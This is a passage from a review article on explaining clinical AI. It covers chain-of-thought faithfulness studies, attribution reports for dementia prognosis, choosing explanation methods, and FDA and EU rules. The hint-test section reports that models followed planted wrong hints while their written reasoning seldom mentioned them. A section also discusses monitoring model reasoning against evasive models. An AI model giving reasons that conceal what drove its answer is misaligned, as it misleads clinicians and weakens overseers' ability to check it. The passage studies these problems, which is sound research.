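Stronger models gave a similar result. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 exam questions. For every reasoning step, the model had to quote the part of the question it relied on, and the researchers then blacked out that part. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer, and the accuracy of all three models fell slightly. The paper also claims that removals helped more often than they harmed, but it bases this on comparing the share of wrong answers that were corrected with the share of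 right answers that became wrong, and ChatGPT-5 had only eight wrong answers.

### Asking the model what would change its answer

A model that understands why its diagnosis is right should also be able to name a small change to the case that would make a different answer right. *Beyond Accuracy* (Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) gave this task to the same six models, again with 150 questions. MedGemma succeeded on one question by doubling a patient's weight from 50 to 100 kg, which doubled the correct dose of heparin from 1,500 to 3,000 units. GPT-4o-mini failed on a question about a man with inflamed bowels because it changed the patient's sex, which did not change the answer.

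The models succeeded in only 228 of 900 attempts (25.3%) to make a small change that led to a different target answer. MedGemma succeeded 63.3% of the time, but DeepSeek only 10.0%, although it answered 82% of the original questions correctly. Part of the difficulty came from the task, because the target was the first other option on the list, and there may be no small change that leads to it. Purkayastha and colleagues point out that they did not measure faithfulness. A model could rely on exactly the findings it cites and still be bad at inventing alternatives. Language models judged whether the changes were realistic, and no clinician checked them.

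The same study added a description such as "45-year-old Black male" to each case, and 20.3% of the answers changed. This result is hard to interpret because the added age and sex were always the same and often contradicted the case. One prompt introduced a 45-year-old man and then described a 25-year-old woman.

### Planting a hint

In the hint test, the tester first records the model's answer to a question. The tester then asks again with an added cue, such as "the correct answer is option B", where B is wrong. If the model switches to B, the hint almost certainly caused the change, and faithful reasoning should mention it. *MedOmni-45°* (2025), a medical benchmark, scores reasoning on this principle:

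acknowledgement rate = (changed answers whose reasoning mentions the hint) / (all changed answers)

Turpin and colleagues made this kind of test well known in 2023. They planted biasing cues in prompts, such as putting the correct option in the same position in every example, and found that models' explanations could misrepresent why the models had chosen an answer. Afolabi and colleagues tried a similar cue on their three newer models, and it had almost no effect.

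The three models followed between 74% and 85% of the wrong explicit hints, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint. Claude mentioned it in 51% of cases with a wrong hint, but still followed 80% of the wrong hints. A doctor who adds a mistaken suspicion to a prompt could therefore get it back as a diagnosis, with reasons that seem independent of the prompt.

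Rates of acknowledgement vary widely in other fields. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought, and found that they acknowledged hints at rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. The average was 69.7% with one scoring method and 82.6% with another, so deciding whether a text acknowledges a hint is partly a matter of judgement.

Reasoning that leaves out the hint can still be accurate in other respects. Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test treats incomplete reasoning as unfaithful, even though no short text can describe all of a network's computation. On questions that require several steps, much of the reasoning that failed the hint test was faithful by other measures, over 50% of it for some models. This is a fair objection to calling the whole text unfaithful, but a hint that reversed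 the diagnosis is still what the doctor most needs to know about.

The test also covers only influences the tester thought of, and it works only if the model follows hints. Anthropic has reported that some of its newer models use planted hints much less often than earlier ones, which leaves few cases to score. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) avoids this problem by looking for unfaithful reasoning on ordinary prompts without hints, and finds it at fairly low rates.

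### Editing the reasoning

Testers can also cut the model's written reasoning short, delete a step or insert an error, and then let the model continue to an answer. If the answer stays the same, the model probably did not depend on the part they changed.

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, did this with 14 models on four sets of medical questions. The median change in accuracy was close to zero. For the nine open models they compared, leaving out the reasoning altogether also made little difference, with median accuracy 0.4 points higher without it.

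They also edited the questions, for example by reversing a severity or negating a symptom. When they changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic", one model still reasoned about the acute form and recommended the same drug. Across 11 models, 72.9% of such edits changed neither the answer nor anything relevant in the reasoning. This figure overstates the problem, because the models often had no reason to change their answer. Two clinicians reviewed a sample and found that the original answer was still defensible after 98.5% of the edits. Some edits altered only the patient's age or sex, which good reasoning may not need to mention.

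Xu, Gao and colleagues therefore call the reasoning "decorative", meaning that it did not cause the answer. They call reasoning "unfaithful" only if it also misdescribes what caused the answer. Decorative reasoning can still help a reader check the answer, which may be one reason step-by-step text helped radiologists in the experiment described earlier.

Bhowal and Mahanta (2026) found the opposite in *Position, Not Provenance*, which tested two small models that answer questions about medical images. They changed one clinical detail in each model's reasoning, such as whether a finding was present, so that the text implied a different answer. When they inserted the edited text as if the model had just written it, LLaVA-Med gave the implied answer in 73.5% of cases and MedGemma-4B in 61.6%. Rewordings that kept the meaning changed at most 3.3% of answers.

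The way the researchers inserted the edit also mattered. When they presented the same text as outside evidence, LLaVA-Med followed it in only 33.3% of cases. A single percentage for "faithful reasoning" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the edit was inserted. Both models were also worst at following edits that swapped left and right, a dangerous error in surgery.

Differences in method can explain why the two studies seem to disagree. Xu, Gao and colleagues let the model see the original question, so it could ignore the damaged reasoning and solve the problem again. Bhowal and Mahanta edited texts averaging only 11 to 30 words, which often came close to stating the answer. A model that has just written that the heart is enlarged will naturally answer "yes" when asked whether it is. This shows that the answer depends on the text, but not that the text reflects what the model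 found in the image. When the researchers replaced the image with a grey square, both models followed the edited text more often, with increases ranging from slight to considerable.

### Reasoning that the model needs

Written reasoning is harder to fake when the model needs it to reach the answer. In the heparin question, the dose is 60 mL/kg × 50 kg × 0.5 units/mL. If a model had to write down the first product, 3,000, before halving it, its answer would depend on that number, and changing it to 6,000 should double the dose. Recognising a textbook description of a disease requires no such intermediate result. Models could answer most of the exam questions in these studies directly, so the questions are a poor test of reasoning in harder cases.

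*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (METR, 2025) reports experiments suggesting that chain of thought might contain enough information for developers to monitor a model, even if it doesn't record every influence. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the text to a scratchpad for tasks that require memory or planning. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind used a language model to rate whether people could follow the reasoning and whether it contained everything needed to reach the answer. Leading models scored highly on difficult benchmarks. However, a well-written justification for an answer reached in another way could also score highly, and the researchers recommend their measure only as a complement to tests against evasive models.

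Even when a model needs its written reasoning to reach a diagnosis, that reasoning may be incomplete. A hint could steer the model towards a diagnosis at the start, and every later step could matter even though the text never mentions the hint. A stronger model may also not need written steps for a task that requires them today. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, a 2023 paper by Lanham and colleagues, measured how much models' answers depended on their written reasoning. According to *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, this dependence was greater in a model with 13 billion parameters than in smaller or much larger ones.

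The medical studies do not cover the strongest current models. Afolabi and colleagues came closest, but newer versions have since replaced all three of their models. The other studies mostly tested small open models or older commercial ones such as GPT-4o. The results show that good medical answers can come with reasons that did not produce them, but the rates at which this happened may not apply to the models that doctors use now. The studies also did not test free-text reasoning about a patient's record over time, a gap that *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* also identifies. Tests based on a network's internal activity could eventually help. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, trained a classifier to detect unfaithful reasoning from this activity at each word, but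 hospitals rarely have the access to commercial models that this method requires.

### Putting attributions into words

A language model that describes another model's attributions is easier to check, because the tester can compare the description with the attributions and rerun the model that made the prediction. Kamalov (2026), in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, did both. The prediction model estimated whether a patient with mild memory problems would develop Alzheimer's dementia within three years. Kamalov took patients with complete records, hid the results of up to four tests (MRI, amyloid PET, spinal fluid and genotype), and had language models describe the attributions for a doctor.

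Kamalov's software split each report into separate claims and checked them. For example, if a report stated that a PET scan would not change the assessment, the software restored the hidden scan and reran the prediction. If the prediction changed by at least 10 percentage points, the software counted the claim as false. In the "verified" version, the language model writing the report had to follow a template, and the software returned any false claims to it for correction, up to three times. The language models were three small open models from the Qwen2.5 family and the commercial model Claude Sonnet 5.5.

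| Accuracy of the report | Open models, plain prompt | Open models, verified | Sonnet 5.5, plain prompt | Sonnet 5.5, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions that a test is missing | 48% | 84% | 90% | 95% |
| Gives the right direction for an input's effect | 87% | 88% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Correctly states whether a missing test would change the prediction | 39% | 69% | 17% | 99.9% |

The last row matters most to a doctor deciding which test to order. The attributions don't show how a missing result would affect the assessment, so the narrators had to guess. The open models usually wrote that the test would change the assessment, while Sonnet usually wrote that it would not. Verification helped because it supplied the answer from the rerun. For a test the patient never had, a hospital could not supply that answer and would have to try a range of possible results.

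Verification did not improve claims about direction, such as whether a small hippocampus raised or lowered the risk, because the software missed nearly all of them. In one sample it found 120 claims about direction or ranking, while a language model acting as judge found 8,615 about direction alone. A physician confirmed that 27 of 50 reports from the open models contained a wrong direction or a false statement about the patient, and the software had flagged none of these. Sonnet's near-perfect score for direction should also be treated with some caution, because the judges were other Claude models. Kamalov checked the judges against only 24 reports, which one of them had annotated and the physician had approved.

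Some errors were already in the attributions. Between 12% and 23% of the total credit went to tests whose results the model had not received. The model needed a substitute for each missing result, such as the average value, and SHAP credited the substitute like any other input. A narrator that reported the attributions accurately could therefore say that a PET scan had lowered the patient's risk when there was no scan. Part of this credit may be legitimate, since a model can learn from the fact that a doctor did not order a test. Of the five methods that Kamalov compared, marking missing results with an extra input gave the lowest share, 12%.

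## How should an explanation method be chosen and reported for a clinical use?

The choice of explanation method depends on what someone will do with the explanation. Tadesse and colleagues collected evidence from experiments in which people used explanations for different tasks. They concluded that auditing a model calls for faithfulness, even if the explanation becomes complex. They put stability above faithfulness for "what if" questions, and smoothness above faithfulness for detecting a model's biases. The experiments they cite support the conclusion about audits much better than the other two.

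### Which explanations helped with which tasks?

In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) wrote formulas for which no single explanation could be best in every respect. They computed different explanations of each formula. One was as faithful as possible, another was the most faithful that never changed from case to case, and a third included only a few inputs. They recruited 156 people online to treat imaginary aliens, so that medical knowledge could not help. Each participant learned from ten solved examples and then answered 30 questions. The groups were small, with a median of ten people for each combination of task and explanation.

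In the audit task, participants had to decide whether a doctor had used a forbidden trait called "glow". The faithful explanations worked better than every alternative. Glow's contribution was often very small, for example 0.05, and the simpler explanations could miss it.

In the "what if" task, participants judged whether a risk score would rise or fall after one measurement changed. Among all participants, the unchanging explanation was significantly better than the short one, but not significantly better than the other alternatives. It beat every alternative only among the top-scoring half of each group, which is weaker evidence because that comparison selects people by their results. Some participants who did well with the unchanging explanation had ignored it and worked out the rule from the examples.

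The formula behind this task followed a steady trend with small waves on top, so the exact slope at one point was a poor guide to larger changes, as in the earlier lactate example. Explanations for "what if" questions should still be faithful, but to changes of the size the user is asking about.

For detecting biases, Tadesse and colleagues rely on an experiment in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021). The 1,150 online participants saw images with a network's answers and, in most groups, a heatmap. They then predicted the network's answers for new images without heatmaps. One network distinguished huskies from wolves largely by the background. After 15 examples, participants who had seen Grad-CAM maps correctly predicted 84% of its answers, compared with 63% for those who had seen no maps.

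Colin and colleagues did not vary smoothness separately from other properties, so the preference for smooth maps is an interpretation. Grad-CAM's coarse maps may have worked because the background is a large region. When the network had to distinguish two families of leaves by their veins and edges, plain gradients and SmoothGrad helped most, and Grad-CAM's benefit was not significant. No method helped participants predict the network's answers for two similar species of fox, which it often confused. Colin and colleagues suggest that a heatmap shows where to look but not what the network detected there.

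Faithfulness scores from the deletion test did not predict which maps would help. This may be because a faithful map can be too hard to read, but the deletion test is also an imperfect measure of faithfulness.

### Matching properties to clinical uses

None of these participants was a clinician using a medical model, so the table extends the findings by inference from what each user needs to do.

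| Use | What matters most | What matters less |
|---|---|---|
| An auditor checks for a forbidden input | Faithfulness, even for small contributions | Brevity |
| A developer looks for shortcuts | Faithfulness and fine detail | Plausibility |
| A clinician decides what to check in a patient | Faithfulness of the reasons shown, input stability, familiar terms | A complete list |
| A researcher lists risk factors | Retraining stability, with correlated inputs grouped | Faithfulness to one particular model |

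Implausible explanations are useful to a developer looking for shortcuts, because a highlighted side marker or chest drain is the kind of feature they are trying to find. Using coarse and detailed maps together can help, since a shortcut may be a whole background or a few pixels.

A clinician at the bedside has time for only a few reasons. Nofshin and colleagues found some support for short explanations under time pressure, but again only among the top-scoring participants. Shortening the list is safe only if the remaining reasons are still shown with their true contributions to the risk and the screen shows how much of the risk they leave out. The reasons also shouldn't change because of ordinary measurement error, or the clinician may check the wrong thing. Stability across retraining matters when the hospital updates the model.

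A researcher listing risk factors has the opposite priorities, because the list should describe patients in general and not one trained model.

### The proposal by FDA staff

In *Evaluating Explainability*, Lago and colleagues propose that developers test an explanation for consistency (input stability), plausibility and fidelity (faithfulness), in that order. Explanations that pass go on to a test of usefulness with medical professionals, who might do the same task with and without the explanation.

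The accompanying scorecard has a descriptive part and a part for test results. The descriptive part names the method and software version, the intended users, the task and the model. It also lists known failures and describes how the developers validated the explanation. The proposal sets no pass marks, so developers have to define and justify them for each application. The published article states that it does not represent FDA policy.

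Lago and colleagues applied the first three criteria to the 150 synthetic mammograms mentioned earlier. They had trained the detector on fatty breasts with lesions of 7 mm radius and tested it on 5 mm lesions so that it would make some mistakes. They compared two heatmap methods that use a network's feature maps. Ablation-CAM switches off parts of the network and measures the effect on the output. Eigen-CAM extracts the main pattern in the feature maps without using the output.

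Ablation-CAM's heatmaps matched the lesions significantly better than Eigen-CAM's. To test fidelity, Lago and colleagues randomised layers of the network and, separately, masked the region each heatmap highlighted most strongly. Masking Eigen-CAM's region left the detector's accuracy largely intact, which suggests the detector did not need that region. The researchers rated Ablation-CAM the more faithful method.

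One of their examples shows why a scorecard has to state how each result was scored. When they masked the highlighted region, the prediction stayed the same but the heatmap changed a lot. They count this as a sign of high fidelity, but a deletion test would count the unchanged prediction against the heatmap.

### Should plausibility come before faithfulness?

Lago and colleagues want to filter out poor explanations before medical experts spend time on them. But checking plausibility before faithfulness, as they do, could discard explanations that reveal a flaw in the model. For example, their heatmap highlighting printed patient information is faithful but implausible. If an explanation must be plausible to go further, this heatmap fails before anyone tests its faithfulness, and a less faithful method that highlights the breast could take its place.

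Testing faithfulness before plausibility would save just as much of the experts' time, since both tests come before the study with clinicians. It might save more, because deletion and randomisation tests don't need expert outlines, which plausibility tests usually do. Developers should still measure plausibility, but a low score should lead them to investigate the model rather than reject the explanation.

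Testing explanation methods for consistency first carries a similar risk, because it favours explanations that never change over faithful explanations of a model whose output changes sharply when its input changes slightly.

Jin, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI in Medical Image Analysis*, put faithfulness before plausibility. Their Clinical XAI Guidelines (XAI stands for explainable AI) have five criteria:

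- clinicians can understand the explanation without technical knowledge;
- it is relevant to how they reason about the case;
- it truthfully reflects the model's decision process;
- its plausibility is informative, meaning that explanations look plausible when the model is right and implausible when it is wrong;
- the computer produces it quickly enough.

Developers use the first two criteria to choose a type of explanation, such as a heatmap or a list of similar cases, and the other criteria to choose a method.

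Jin and colleagues based the guidelines partly on a study with 30 neurosurgeons. One neurosurgeon would not trust a system whose heatmaps highlighted areas outside the tumour, but would be "very reassured that the system is telling me that". This is a good reason not to discard implausible explanations early.

### How 16 heatmap methods fared

Jin and colleagues tested 16 heatmap methods on two MRI tasks, grading brain tumours and finding tears in the meniscus (cartilage in the knee). For each task they trained five networks that differed only in their random seed. They ran a deletion test and scored each heatmap by comparing the drop in performance with the drop from a randomly shuffled heatmap, so a score of 0 means no better than random.

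| Method | Brain tumours | Knee |
|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.53 | −0.04 |
| LIME | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.48 | −0.05 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.18 | −0.04 |
| Plain gradient | 0.09 | −0.05 |

Several methods did well on brain tumours, but none beat the random heatmaps on knees. A developer who chose LIME for its good score on tumours would have had no warning that it would fail on knee scans. Guided backpropagation's leading score also calls for caution, because the method acted as an edge detector in the randomisation test.

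To assess informative plausibility, Jin and colleagues measured how much of each heatmap lay in clinically important regions, giving more weight to the types of scan the network relied on. Occlusion separated right from wrong answers best on brain tumours, with median scores of 0.55 for right answers and 0.24 for wrong ones, but the ranges overlapped too much for a doctor to use the score to spot mistakes. On knees, both medians were 0.20. Jin and colleagues conclude that none of the 16 methods is suitable for clinical use.

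That verdict is reasonable for the knee model but less clear-cut for brain tumours, because the guidelines set no pass mark for truthfulness either. Also, if a model reaches correct answers through a shortcut, a faithful explanation will look implausible, so the plausibility test would give the method a low score for exposing the flaw.

Some methods were too slow for urgent decisions. On the brain scans, Grad-CAM took 0.7 seconds per heatmap, LIME took about seven and a half minutes, and a sampling method for Shapley values took 37 minutes.

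### An example: an alarm for deteriorating patients

Suppose a hospital has a model that uses vital signs and blood tests to estimate a ward patient's risk of dying or needing intensive care within 24 hours. An alarm sounds when the estimated risk reaches 20%. The hospital wants to show doctors and nurses the reasons for the estimate so that they know what to check. Before choosing a post-hoc explanation method, the developers should find out whether an additive model or points score would be accurate enough to replace the model.

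If they keep the model, they need a baseline that suits the question. Staff responding to an alarm will often ask what has changed, so the patient's values from the day before are a sensible choice. If the risk has risen from 6% to 24%, the explanation might attribute 10 percentage points to breathing rate, 5 to lactate and 3 to kidney function. The screen should label these as changes since yesterday, because the list leaves out age and long-standing illness.

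To test faithfulness, the developers can put yesterday's breathing rate back into the record and run the model again. If the risk should fall to 14% according to the explanation but falls only to 15%, the error is one percentage point. They should repeat this for many patients, changing both single inputs and groups of inputs, and compare the errors with those of a shuffled list. A large average error means that a short list of separate contributions describes the model badly. Randomising the model's weights would provide a further check.

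The developers should also check whether the model uses the fact that someone ordered a test. Doctors often measure lactate because they are already worried, so an alarm based on the order would partly reflect that worry. The developers can test for this by changing the record of the order while keeping everything else the same.

To test input stability, the developers should change the inputs in ways that resemble real errors. A nurse who counts breaths for 30 seconds and doubles the result will be off by two if one breath is missed, so the developers can change the respiratory rate by two. They can also vary lactate within the laboratory's measurement error and shift the recorded times slightly. They should then count how often the main reason changes, using only cases in which the predicted risk hardly changes. Running the explanation method twice on unchanged data shows how much of this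 instability comes from the method's own random sampling.

Comparing SHAP, LIME and direct substitution of yesterday's values can expose mistakes in any of them. If they conflict, direct substitution is the best guide here, because it answers the question staff are asking. The developers should also retrain the model perhaps 20 times, with different seeds and samples of patients. Today's alarm can be useful even if the retrained models' explanations differ. But if creatinine and cystatin C keep swapping ranks, the screen should show kidney function as one reason, and staff should expect the displayed reasons to change after an update.

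Finally, clinicians should respond to past cases with the alarm alone or with the alarm and its reasons. The cases should include false alarms and patients whose deterioration the model missed. Suppose the reasons improve responses to true alarms by 6 percentage points and worsen responses to false ones by 4. With equal numbers of each, the average gain is 1 point. If only one alarm in four is true on the wards, there is an average loss of 1.5 points:

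0.25 × 6 − 0.75 × 4 = −1.5

Whether that loss is acceptable depends on the harm involved, since overlooking a deteriorating patient is usually worse than an unnecessary check. The hospital should decide this, and set its pass marks, before seeing the results.

The scorecard should then give enough detail for someone else to repeat the tests. The figures in this table are invented:

| Property | Uninformative entry | Useful entry |
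|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | "High" | Average error of 1.4 points after restoring yesterday's values, against 5.2 for a shuffled list |
| Input stability | "Robust" | The main reason changes in 6% of cases when breathing rate is off by two and the risk stays within one point |
| Retraining stability | "Reproducible" | Kidney function keeps its rank in 19 of 20 retrained models, creatinine alone in 11 |
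| Usefulness | "Clinicians found it helpful" | Correct responses rise by 6 points for true alarms and fall by 4 for false ones |

### What the law requires in the United States

American law mentions something like an explanation, but mainly as a condition for avoiding regulation. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets a law that excludes some software from the definition of a medical device. Under the version issued on 29 January, software must meet four criteria to be excluded. It must not analyse medical images or continuous signals, it must work with ordinary medical information, it must support a professional's decision instead of replacing it, and it must let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendation.

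Software that reads X-rays therefore remains a device however good its heatmaps are. The deterioration alarm would probably be one too. For example, the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules for software that estimates cardiovascular risk from facts such as weight, smoking and blood pressure, but it does intend to enforce them if the software predicts an event within the next 24 hours. The alarm would also be a device if it used readings from a continuous monitor.

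According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that developers satisfy the criterion about independent review by stating the intended use, the patient population and the required inputs, and by describing in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm. The agency will also consider how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is, according to an article in the National Law Review. A doctor with two minutes to respond to an alarm may be unable to review the basis for it, even if the screen displays that basis.

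The guidance is not binding, although the four criteria are law. It also doesn't set out requirements for software that is a device. For those products, the FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices recommends that labelling describe the model's inputs, performance and limitations. Neither document requires a particular explanation method.

### What the law requires in the European Union

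Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Their instructions for use must cover accuracy and foreseeable risks and, where applicable, include information that helps explain the output. The article does not specify an explanation method or a test of faithfulness.

This duty does not apply yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it in July. Under *Article 113* of the EU AI Act, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III. For high-risk AI in products already covered by safety legislation, it will apply from 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas. This later date covers medical devices, according to the National Law Review, so it is the relevant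 one for most of the models discussed here.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision about them on a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. A hospital could owe such an explanation for an emergency triage system, which Annex III lists, but not for a radiology model that is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

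The right applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. The law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* that the amendments leave unchanged any dates they do not specifically address. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk start only in December 2027, so it is unclear how useful the right will be before then. Even afterwards, the right concerns the hospital's decision, which may rest on much more than the model's output, so an attribution of the risk score would explain only part of it.

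### Showing reliability instead

Cabitza and Parimbelli (2026) propose showing clinicians information about a model's reliability instead of explanations. For the deterioration alarm, the screen might show that 22 of the last 100 patients on this ward with a similar score deteriorated within 24 hours. It might also warn that the model was trained on few patients of this age or with this disease.

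Such statements are easier to check than a heatmap, because the hospital can compare them with what happened to patients. The neurosurgeons in Jin and colleagues' study also wanted this kind of information, including the model's performance, training data and confidence, whereas the heatmaps left them puzzled about why the highlighted areas mattered. Much of what the FDA recommends for independent review is also information of this kind.

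However, reliability figures describe groups of patients, and an individual alarm can still result from an error. If someone types a lactate of 40 instead of 4.0, the alarm may sound even if its record is excellent. A short list of reasons with lactate at the top would give the nurse a chance to notice the error. A model can also have a good record because it uses a shortcut, as the pneumothorax models did when most of their patients already had chest drains. Developers and auditors would therefore still need faithful explanations, even if clinicians never saw them.

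To decide what to show at the bedside, a hospital could add a third group to its study. Clinicians in this group would see the alarm with reliability information but no reasons. If they recognise false alarms better than colleagues who see the reasons, and respond to true alarms just as well, the hospital should show the reliability information.
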